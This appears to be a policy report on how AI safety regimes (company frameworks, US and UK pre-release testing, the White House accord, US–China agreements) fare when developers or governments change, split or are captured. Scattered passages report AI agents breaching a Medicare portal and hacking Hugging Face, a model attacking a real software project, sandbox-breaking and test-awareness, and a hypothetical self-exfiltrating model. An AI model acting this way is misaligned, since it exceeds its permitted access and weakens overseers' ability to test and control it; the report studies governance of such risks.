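# Whether AI safety regimes hold when developers or governments are unstable, divided or captured

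## What AI safety regimes are and how the actors behind them can fail

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, tests, public bodies and agreements that companies and governments use to try to keep advanced AI safe. In late 2026 it has four layers: policies that AI companies write for themselves, tests that governments run on new models, statutes, and agreements between states. Nobody designed these layers as a single system, and some are much more binding than others.

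### The four layers

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, supply the first layer. Most publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards apply at each level of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can change these policies themselves. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, also made a joint pledge at the White House in September 2026.

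Pre-release testing is the second layer, in which a government or other outside body examines a model before the developer offers it to users. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all the major American developers take part. But participation is voluntary and CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.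 Microsoft announced a similar agreement with CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Statutes bind companies whether or not they agree. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Members of Congress had drafted bills that would write CAISI into federal law, but none had passed as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

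The fourth layer is the thinnest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. Neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to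 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The case for AI safety regimes rests on what the models can do. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws in software that experts had missed for decades. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that attackers could use the same skill, and expected Chinese models to match it soon. By November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was speaking of "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

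Models also misbehave with no attacker involved. Many now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on live computer systems with little supervision. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In June, one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A trained model can also be copied, because it consists of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware can run the model and strip out the developer's safeguards.

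### Five ways an actor can fail

Behind each layer stand companies, agencies and governments. They can fail in five ways that matter here.

- *Change of government* brings in lawful successors with other aims. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute five months after taking office, and its commerce secretary presented the new name as a break with the old approach to regulation.
- *Fracture* is the splitting of a company or state into groups that no longer obey one authority. Eleven American states took no part in the presidential election of 1864, because they had seceded and answered to a rival government.
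- *Capture* is the steady bending of a public body's decisions towards a private interest and away from the public one, by that interest's own efforts. Developers would have captured a testing body if, by lobbying it and hiring away its staff, they had brought it to set only tests that their models were sure to pass.
- *State breakdown* occurs when a government can no longer enforce its decisions, and so may lose custody (physical and technical control) of dangerous assets such as warheads, data centres or model weights. The Congolese state came close to this after independence in 1960, when the army mutinied and two provinces broke away.
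- *Decisions that ignore consequences* come from actors whom the prospect of loss does not restrain. *The Shattered Leviathan*, an essay on AI governance, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

This report tests the claim that plans for controlling AI assume actors who are stable, rational and unified. The claim is plausible. A safety framework does little once the company that wrote it goes bankrupt or is sold. An incident channel between countries helps only if both sides would rather prevent a disaster than exploit one, and only if the official who answers can speak for the whole country. Political scientists call a state or company a "unitary actor" when they treat it as if it had one will and one set of aims.

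The US government was divided in 2026. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. CAISI, in another department, later renegotiated its agreement to test Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days amid White House concern over his ties to Anthropic. In November, Bessent had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary over chip exports to China.

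These divisions fall well short of fracture, and the testing agreements went through during the quarrel. So the claim is too strong if it means that any division will make a regime fail. It is harder to determine how much division a given regime can withstand.

### The narrow corridor

One reason to expect more strain is that AI may itself unsettle the governments needed to control it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) makes this argument at length, using a framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). In that framework, liberty depends on a rough balance between the capacity of the state and the power of society. The book calls the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes, and places free societies between an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", which is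 strong enough to suppress society.

That space is narrow for several reasons. People want a state strong enough to enforce rules, but they also want limits on it. State and society both keep trying to enlarge their power. The point of balance differs from country to country, so one country can't simply import another's institutions. New technology and competition between states can also shift the balance.

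Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have either effect. They define AGI as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on most mental tasks.

AI can push governments towards despotism by making enforcement cheaper. Much everyday freedom exists because officials cannot watch everything. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learnt the habit from human drivers, whom the police mostly let off, but every instance was visible once a machine did it. Cheap AI monitoring could bring the same strictness to people. Replacing civil servants with AI agents could also push governments towards despotism, because human officials exercise discretion and feel some loyalty to the public. Without them, a very few people at the top end up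 making the decisions unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of control.

Diffusion pushes in the opposite direction. If private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do, they could build financial structures too intricate for officials to follow, or overwhelm agencies with the activity of billions of AI agents. The state would first lose capacity and then legitimacy.

This argument relies on analogy with the printing press, industrialisation and the internet, and it does not settle which push is stronger. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to quantify the idea by using language models to rate countries' state power and social power over time. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor, with the United States tilting somewhat further towards the state. Iran leaves it after 1979 and China after 1949, both towards state dominance.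 The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends at about 3.2 on both scales, while Colombia ends at 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state. Most of these placements match the labels in Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but this is weak confirmation because the language models have probably learnt from text about the book. If the placements are even roughly right, the incident channel of September 2026 connects a state inside the corridor with one outside it, and an international regime cannot count on all its members being free societies.

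*The Shattered Leviathan* argues that Bullock and colleagues consider actors who want power, legitimacy or stability but overlook those who want to destroy the state. This is a little unfair, because their paper does mention malicious actors and AI-assisted coups. The essay is stronger on remedies. Deterrence does not work on people who value their goal above their lives. Integrating them into society does not help much either, since many of Aum's members were already well integrated. The only options the essay leaves are close monitoring of what people ask AI systems, control over the answers, and ideological vetting of the overseers, all of which move the state towards despotism. A safeguard against one kind of failure can therefore cause another, so an assessment of a regime has to count both.

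### Destabilisation of the United States as a risk multiplier

Since 2022, writers on internet forums concerned with catastrophic risk have made a related case about the United States. They treat its destabilisation as a risk multiplier, meaning that it raises the odds of many other disasters. They argue that polarisation makes a contested transfer of power more likely. If a power grab follows and succeeds, the resulting authoritarian government has reason to rush AI into use against its opponents and less reason to listen to specialists who urge caution. If the power grab fails, civil conflict may follow in the country where many of the leading developers and safety researchers work. In either case, rivals see an opportunity and cooperation on AI lapses.

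In *How Civil Wars Start* (2022), the political scientist Barbara Walter puts the chance of the first step, an outbreak of civil conflict, at roughly 4% a year in countries that are part democracy and part autocracy and whose politics has organised along ethnic lines. Over a decade, that is about one chance in three. But most ratings do not put the United States in that class, and the class may be a proxy for weak government, which does not describe the US government well.

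*The U.S. is becoming less stable*, an August 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, is far more cautious. It cites the storming of the Capitol, the third of Americans who doubted the 2020 presidential election, and attempts to extend political control over the civil service. It advises readers who put the chance of serious repression or further backsliding in the West at zero to raise it to 1% a decade. One commenter thought the risk was higher and concentrated in the next couple of presidential elections, and feared that a successful "bureaucratic coup" would substantially undercut international cooperation on AI. Another replied that disputed elections were not new, listing those of 1800, 1824, 1876, 1960 and 2000.

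Walter's figure and the post's measure different things, but the gap between them suggests how little anyone knows about the risk. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. The present regime depends so heavily on American companies and agencies that trouble in Washington would affect all four layers, whether the yearly risk is large or tiny.

### Why stability is not enough

A serious objection to this argument is that stable actors can run bad regimes and that instability sometimes removes them. The history that Bullock and colleagues give supports this objection. They hope to preserve limits on government that grew out of the European wars of religion, the English revolution of 1688, and the American and French revolutions. China's government has been stable in some respects, though it has been on the state-dominated side of the corridor since 1949.

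A regime can also be poor even when every actor behind it remains committed to it. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were any good. AI may even make bad rules harder to change. Bullock and colleagues warn that perfect enforcement could entrench existing law, because lax enforcement leaves room for judgement and for society to change.

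The reply refutes the idea that a durable regime is necessarily a good one, but it is a much weaker argument for upheaval. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post on AI and the distribution of power, observes that bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule, and credits the survival of the United States more to its checks and balances than to the quality of its presidents. On that view, a safety regime should be judged by whether people can correct or replace a failing actor while keeping the safeguards in place.

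Anyone judging a regime can test it in a fixed order, starting with a list of everyone it depends on, since each later test removes or corrupts someone on that list. The next test is a change of government, the most ordinary shock, followed by the breakup, takeover or failure of a developer, and then capture. Later tests check how a government could misuse the safety powers themselves, and then who would keep custody of the models and machines in a coup or state collapse. Agreements and deterrence between states come late because they share the weaknesses of the governments that make them. The last step is to choose designs that can outlast the people who set them up.

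## Listing who a safety regime depends on

Before testing a safety regime, an assessor needs a list of the people and bodies that could bring it down. It is easiest to take one safeguard at a time, because a company that is essential to one may have nothing to do with the next. For each safeguard, the assessor writes down:

- who orders it
- who pays for it
- who carries it out
- who can see a breach
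- who can cancel it, with what notice and at what cost

The last line usually matters most. California's SB 53 and a developer's own safety framework may require much the same precautions. But to repeal SB 53, legislators would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it, which takes months and happens in public. A developer's executives can rewrite their framework whenever they like, and SB 53 only requires them to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

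The line about breaches is there because a safeguard can lapse without anyone cancelling it. If only the developer knows that it skipped a test, nobody outside will object. Secret rules have a similar effect, since people who haven't read a rule can't tell when a company breaks it. The White House's testing framework, for example, is unpublished, and smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

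### Why "the government" is too large an entry

Each entry should name someone whose refusal alone would stop the safeguard. Entries like "the government" and "the company" rarely identify such a person. The political scientist Graham Allison gave the classic explanation in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which uses three models to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

In the rational actor model, a state is a single decision-maker that picks the option that best serves its aims. On this account, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba to protect an ally or to catch up with American nuclear forces. People use this model whenever they ask what "China" or "OpenAI" wants.

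Allison's organisational model treats a government as a set of large organisations that mostly follow routines, rather than as a single decision-maker. It explains why Soviet crews did not camouflage their missile sites, which let American spy planes photograph them. This puzzled American analysts because the Soviet state was trying to keep the sites secret, but it makes sense if the crews built them as they always had at home, where nobody bothered with camouflage.

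The last model describes bargaining among officials with different jobs and amounts of influence. President Kennedy's military chiefs pressed for air strikes, his defence secretary preferred a naval blockade, and the blockade emerged from days of argument. On this view, a government may make a decision that few of its members would have chosen alone.

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the bargaining model understates presidents' responsibility, since a president appoints these officials and decides which of them to listen to. His objection is reasonable, at least for matters that a president follows closely. Most AI safeguards do not get such attention for long. When one does, the president can overrule everyone else, so the president needs a separate line on the list.

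An assessor can best apply the models by asking questions about each entry. Would keeping the safeguard serve this actor's interests? Which routine does the safeguard rely on, and who runs it? Which officials would have to agree, and what would each lose?

Companies need the same treatment. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI did not heed staff concerns about the security of its models months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An assessor who had written "OpenAI" under "who can see a breach" would have been wrong to assume that the company would act just because someone there could see the danger.

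### The White House Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a good test of the method because its text is only one page long. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

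The companies accepted four duties. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop the models from breaking into other systems. It is to give an internal team the power to check those controls and fix faults. An independent outside auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee is to oversee all this and receive the reports.

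A bargaining account of this document fits the reporting better than a rational actor account, in which the US government chose self-regulation. Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and he circulated a draft before the executives met Trump. Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed, so the safety of American frontier AI also depends on companies outside the accord.

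The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

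Here is how the list looks for the audit alone.

| Question | External audit under the Joint Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Who orders it? | Nobody with legal authority. Six executives promised it, and White House officials agreed a hiring date with the companies. |
| Who pays for it? | The developer, which also chooses the auditor. |
| Who carries it out? | The auditor, with whatever access the developer's staff provide. |
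| Who can see a breach? | The auditor, the internal team and the board committee. None of the four duties includes a report to the government or the public. |
| Who can cancel it, and with what notice? | The developer, with none. |
| At what cost? | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit from a regulator. |

The penalty for breaking the accord is the hardest entry to fill in, because the signatories did not specify the government's role. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly likes the accord, asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether punishment would stop at fines or extend to keeping a model off the market. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks a public promise. As Duball noted, Trump named the Justice Department,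 the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. He did not mention the FTC.

Cato concludes that officials have wide latitude to punish developers with little justification. The opposite danger, that nobody acts because no agency is responsible, seems at least as likely. Either outcome is possible under the accord, so an accurate list of who the regime depends on would include an "unknown" entry.

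The task force might fill the gap. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's own model testers. The task force took its first "action" in October, in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). But the president announced this new body and could presumably dissolve it as easily.

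Courts belong on the list too, though they had no part in the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A judge could therefore stop part of the regime even if every signatory still supported it.

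### The British institute's voluntary access

Britain's case looks sturdier because a public body does the testing, but it still depends on developers' cooperation. Ministers set the task of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), taxpayers fund it, and its own researchers run the evaluations. The developer belongs under "who can cancel it", because AISI needs the developer to hand over a model before release and gets it by agreement. AISI describes its work on unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 as part of "an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic".

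On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without first submitting it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and it did give access to similar American organisations. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Around the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The British government responded mildly in public, with a Cabinet Office spokesperson saying that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

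Allison's models each suggest a different reason for the refusal. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and had fought with Washington for much of the year. If it acted as a single calculating actor, it might have decided that good relations with the White House mattered more than British goodwill.

A routine release process could have excluded AISI without anyone deciding to do so. In June, the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. When officials lifted the controls at the end of that month, only a limited group of approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. If Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 through the same channel, AISI, as a foreign institute, would have been excluded by default.

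The decision may instead have come from bargaining between Anthropic and American officials. Some people in the British government suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a Financial Times report. Nobody has confirmed this, and the retelling is a weak source.

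Britain's remedy depends on the explanation. It could offer a calculating company better terms, ask for a place on the approved list, or take the matter up with Washington. Whichever explanation is right, American officials belong on the dependency list under "who can cancel it". The June controls had already cut off foreign users of these models, so those officials could interrupt a British safeguard whether or not they did so in September.

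By 25 September, Anthropic had declined to submit a second model and OpenAI was reportedly withholding one too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI later regained access, and was one of three outside bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). In between, AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of a July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a security test. They were still cooperating on incidents while release testing was in doubt, which is hard to describe if "Anthropic" is one entry with one attitude to AISI.

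The episode gives rough estimates of notice and harm. British officials had little warning that they could rely on, and Anthropic received some awkward press coverage. A later test suggests that the harm to Britain could have been much greater. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their defences, a warning that depended on AISI having access to the model.

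Even a tester with full access may learn less about a model than its place on the list suggests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### The arithmetic of dependence

If a safety regime needs every actor on its list to keep cooperating, a longer list makes it more likely to fail. Suppose a British pre-release test depends on seven actors: the developer's leadership, the staff who give testers access, the US officials who control exports, the White House, the responsible minister in London, the Treasury that funds AISI, and AISI's own researchers. If each has an independent 3% chance of dropping out in any year, and none returns, the probability that the regime survives one year is 0.97^7, or about 81%. Over five years, it falls to 0.97^(7×5),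 or about 34%.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the yearly risk for any of the seven, and it surely differs between them. The figures are useful for showing how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of lasting five years |
| --- | --- |
| Seven actors, each with a 3% yearly risk | 34% |
| Four actors, each with a 3% yearly risk | 54% |
| Seven actors, each with a 1.5% yearly risk | 59% |
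| Seven actors, each with an independent substitute | 87% |
| Seven actors who only ever drop out together | 86% |

Adding substitutes helps far more than halving everyone's risk of leaving. A place on the list with a substitute falls empty only if both occupants leave within the five years. The probability of that is about 2%, compared with 14% for a place with one occupant.

The last row shows that linked failures can help a regime that needs all seven actors. If each actor's own risk stays at 3%, failures that coincide leave fewer separate occasions on which an actor leaves. Linkage hurts when one event would remove both an actor and its substitute, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both then goes back up from 2% to 14%, and the substitute adds nothing. Linkage also hurts when it adds to the seven separate risks. A shared shock with a 2% yearly chance of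 ending the whole regime would lower the regime's chance of survival from 34% to about 31%.

In September 2026, the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly withholding models from AISI. This hints that losing one developer's cooperation may be linked to losing the other's, so an assessor should hesitate to count OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic. American testers did have access to Mythos 5.1, and they could stand in for AISI if the aim was only to have someone examine the model. They were a poor substitute if the British government wanted to know what the model could do to British networks.

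The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats every departure as permanent. Anthropic, for example, returned within about two months. If seven actors were each absent 3% of the time but always returned, all seven would be present about 81% of the time, however long the regime lasted. That is much better than 34%, although a developer can release a dangerous model during a short gap as easily as during a long one.

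### Who has to act when a safeguard fails

The list so far covers safeguards meant to prevent harm. If they fail, somebody has to respond, and it may be a different set of people. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers and governments have neglected this, and calls the problem a "robustness gap". A regime is robust in this sense if its policies and institutions keep working when their assumptions prove wrong, warning signs are ambiguous, or conditions change in ways that developers did not expect.

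Mengesha's evidence for the gap is a reading of the literature and a schematic diagram that arranges governance work from prevention to mitigation. Alignment research, testing, limits on use, audits and regulation all count as prevention. Monitoring and incident reporting have begun to get some attention, but there are few proposals for coordination in a crisis. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and a systematic count of policies might give a different result.

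Developers' safety frameworks have clear internal triggers that require a named body to decide on stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of capability. Mengesha finds no such trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, or for a cyberattack that spreads into the safety systems of biology laboratories. Cloud providers, infrastructure operators and several agencies would have to act in such a case, and they might be discussing it together for the first time.

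A safety regime can also depend on rival developers. According to the paper, Anthropic's approach allows it to lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without that safeguard. A rival's actions can therefore lead Anthropic to weaken its safeguards, even though the rival has no authority over the company.

Mengesha argues that crisis planning is neglected because everyone shares the benefit while the planner bears the burden. Vagueness can also help a company when it negotiates with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for disaster.

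The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they did nothing.

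The filings would give an assessor evidence for entries on the dependency list that are now mostly guesses. But Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. The registry would also need its own entry on the list, since it would depend on a public authority to run it, a panel to oversee it and companies willing to file.

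## Testing a regime against a change of government

A new government usually repeals some of a safety regime's rules, renames an agency, replaces its leaders and keeps whatever it finds useful. It rarely abolishes the whole regime. To test for this, an assessor goes back to the list of dependencies and asks, for each safeguard, whether a successor who campaigned against the regime could end it and would want to.

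### Why governments struggle to make believable promises

A government can find it hard to make a believable promise even if nobody expects it to lose an election. People doubt a promise when whoever made it, or a successor, will later gain by breaking it. Economists call this the commitment problem, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic analysis in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, dams will become the better choice. So they build there, and the government pays for the dams.

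The mathematics is short. Suppose the government chooses a policy p₁ now and p₂ later, the public does x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well everything turns out. By the time the government chooses p₂, x₁ is in the past, so the government picks the p₂ for which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

A government that could settle everything at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

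(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do early, multiplied by what that early behaviour is worth. It drops out once the later period arrives, because the early behaviour can no longer change. Unless the term is zero, the government will then want to abandon its own best plan, even if it was honest about the plan and its aims are the same. This is why Kydland and Prescott thought binding rules could do better than the discretion of wise and well-meaning officials.

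Pre-release testing can run into the same problem. Suppose officials want to see models early, with safeguards removed, and promise to use what they learn only to give advice. If they find something alarming, they may prefer to block the model, and a developer who expects this has a reason not to share it. Events in June 2026 gave developers some reason to doubt such promises. In an executive order dated 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump invited developers to share their models and stated that the arrangement gave no authority for mandatory licensing. In the same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5. Officials may have had good reasons, but the executive order gave Anthropic no rights it could enforce in court.

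The government in Kydland and Prescott's model wants the same thing throughout. Elections make the problem worse, because the next government may want the opposite. The political scientist Terry Moe explained how politicians respond, notably in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). A coalition in power knows that its opponents will one day control any agency it builds, and that they could close it or use it for their own ends without owing anyone compensation. So a coalition that expects to lose has a reason to restrict its own agency in advance. It can write detailed duties and deadlines into the statute, give officials fixed terms, place the agency outside the president's departments, or let outside groups sue when the agency does too little.

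An agency can last for decades without ever working well. The protections that stop hostile officials from redirecting it later also stop friendly ones from adapting it now. The winners usually need some of their opponents' votes too, and the opponents can ask for a weaker agency structure in return. When Congress set up workplace safety regulation in 1970, it gave rule-making to the Labor Department, research to a second body and appeals to a third. According to Moe, businesses that opposed strong regulation had good reason to like this division.

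Moe's account also assumes that the coalition has enough votes to pass a statute. The Biden administration did not have them in 2023, when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so it built most of its AI safety policy from an executive order and voluntary agreements. These tools were the quickest to use and the easiest for a successor to undo.

### How long agencies and programmes last

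*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62% of the US government agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, contrary to the common belief that agencies last forever. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports the same study's result as 251 of 426 agencies, or 59%. If the government had created these agencies at an even pace, and each had faced the same risk of termination every year, either figure would imply a yearly risk of between 4% and 5%.

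The political scientist Herbert Kaufman had found a much lower rate in 1976. Only about 15% of the federal agencies in his 1923 sample had disappeared by 1973. Much of the gap is probably because Kaufman tracked only agencies that already existed in 1923, so he missed any that were created and abolished between those years.

Lewis names political turnover as one of the main causes of agency termination, since the risk rises when an agency's opponents gain power. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), reviewing the American research, describe the danger as the formation of an "unfriendly majority". Good performance may offer little protection. British ministers have tended to abolish executive agencies that earlier ministers set up, whether or not the agencies were meeting their targets. This is a bad sign for UK AISI if it hopes to rely on its technical reputation.

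Spending programmes seem to face similar odds. Christopher Berry and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered or ended programmes more often when control of Congress had switched parties, and many ended in the first year of the Reagan administration. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, estimated that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years. That compounds to 34% to 40% over the decade.

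Berry, Burden and Howell (2007), in *Matters of Life and Death*, found that programmes ended sooner when the coalition behind them lost seats and lasted longer when it gained them. Both have happened to the backers of CAISI, which a Democratic administration set up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Democrats lost the presidency and the Senate a year later, then won both houses of Congress in November 2026. At three years old, the centre is still in the decade when programmes are most at risk.

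Lewis (2004) argued in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that agencies also last longer when Congress has insulated them from presidential control, for example by putting a board in charge or limiting the president's choice of appointees. This is a reason to insulate an AI regulator, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems, because Congress may insulate agencies that already have wide support, and that support could explain why they last.

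An agency can also continue to exist in law while doing very little. In 2025, officials from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency put almost all staff on leave at AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes, and ordered an end to almost half of its grants, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*. Congress had not abolished AmeriCorps, so a count of surviving agencies would still have included it.

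### The American case, 2023 to 2026

American AI policy has been through a change of government since 2023, and its parts fared very differently. In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI. It used a Cold War law on defence production to make the developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The AI Safety Institute followed in November. In August 2024, it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk.

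Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. The institute's founding director left soon afterwards, and in June the administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name but did not close it. The administration also tried to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the Senate rejected that plan by 99 votes to 1, which left California free to enact SB 53.

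Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the model's hacking capabilities alarmed national security officials. Jordamøn credits the model with reversing eighteen months of policy against regulation. The White House began to consider mandatory testing before release, and Kevin Hassett, the director of its National Economic Council, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. CAISI announced its three new testing agreements on 5 May. It had rewritten the older ones to reflect directives from Trump's commerce secretary.

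The order that Trump signed in June was much weaker than Hassett's idea. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The final version gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and developers can decline to take part.

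The June order also shifted authority within the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified testing process to decide which models are powerful enough to fall under the order. The order does not mention CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, pointed to the technical expertise concentrated at CAISI. Officials finalised the unpublished framework on 3 August without giving a start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

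By then CAISI had lost another director. Chris Fall, who took over after Collin Burns's four days in the job, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Later in the year Trump ordered agencies to use his preferred term, "super intelligence", in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

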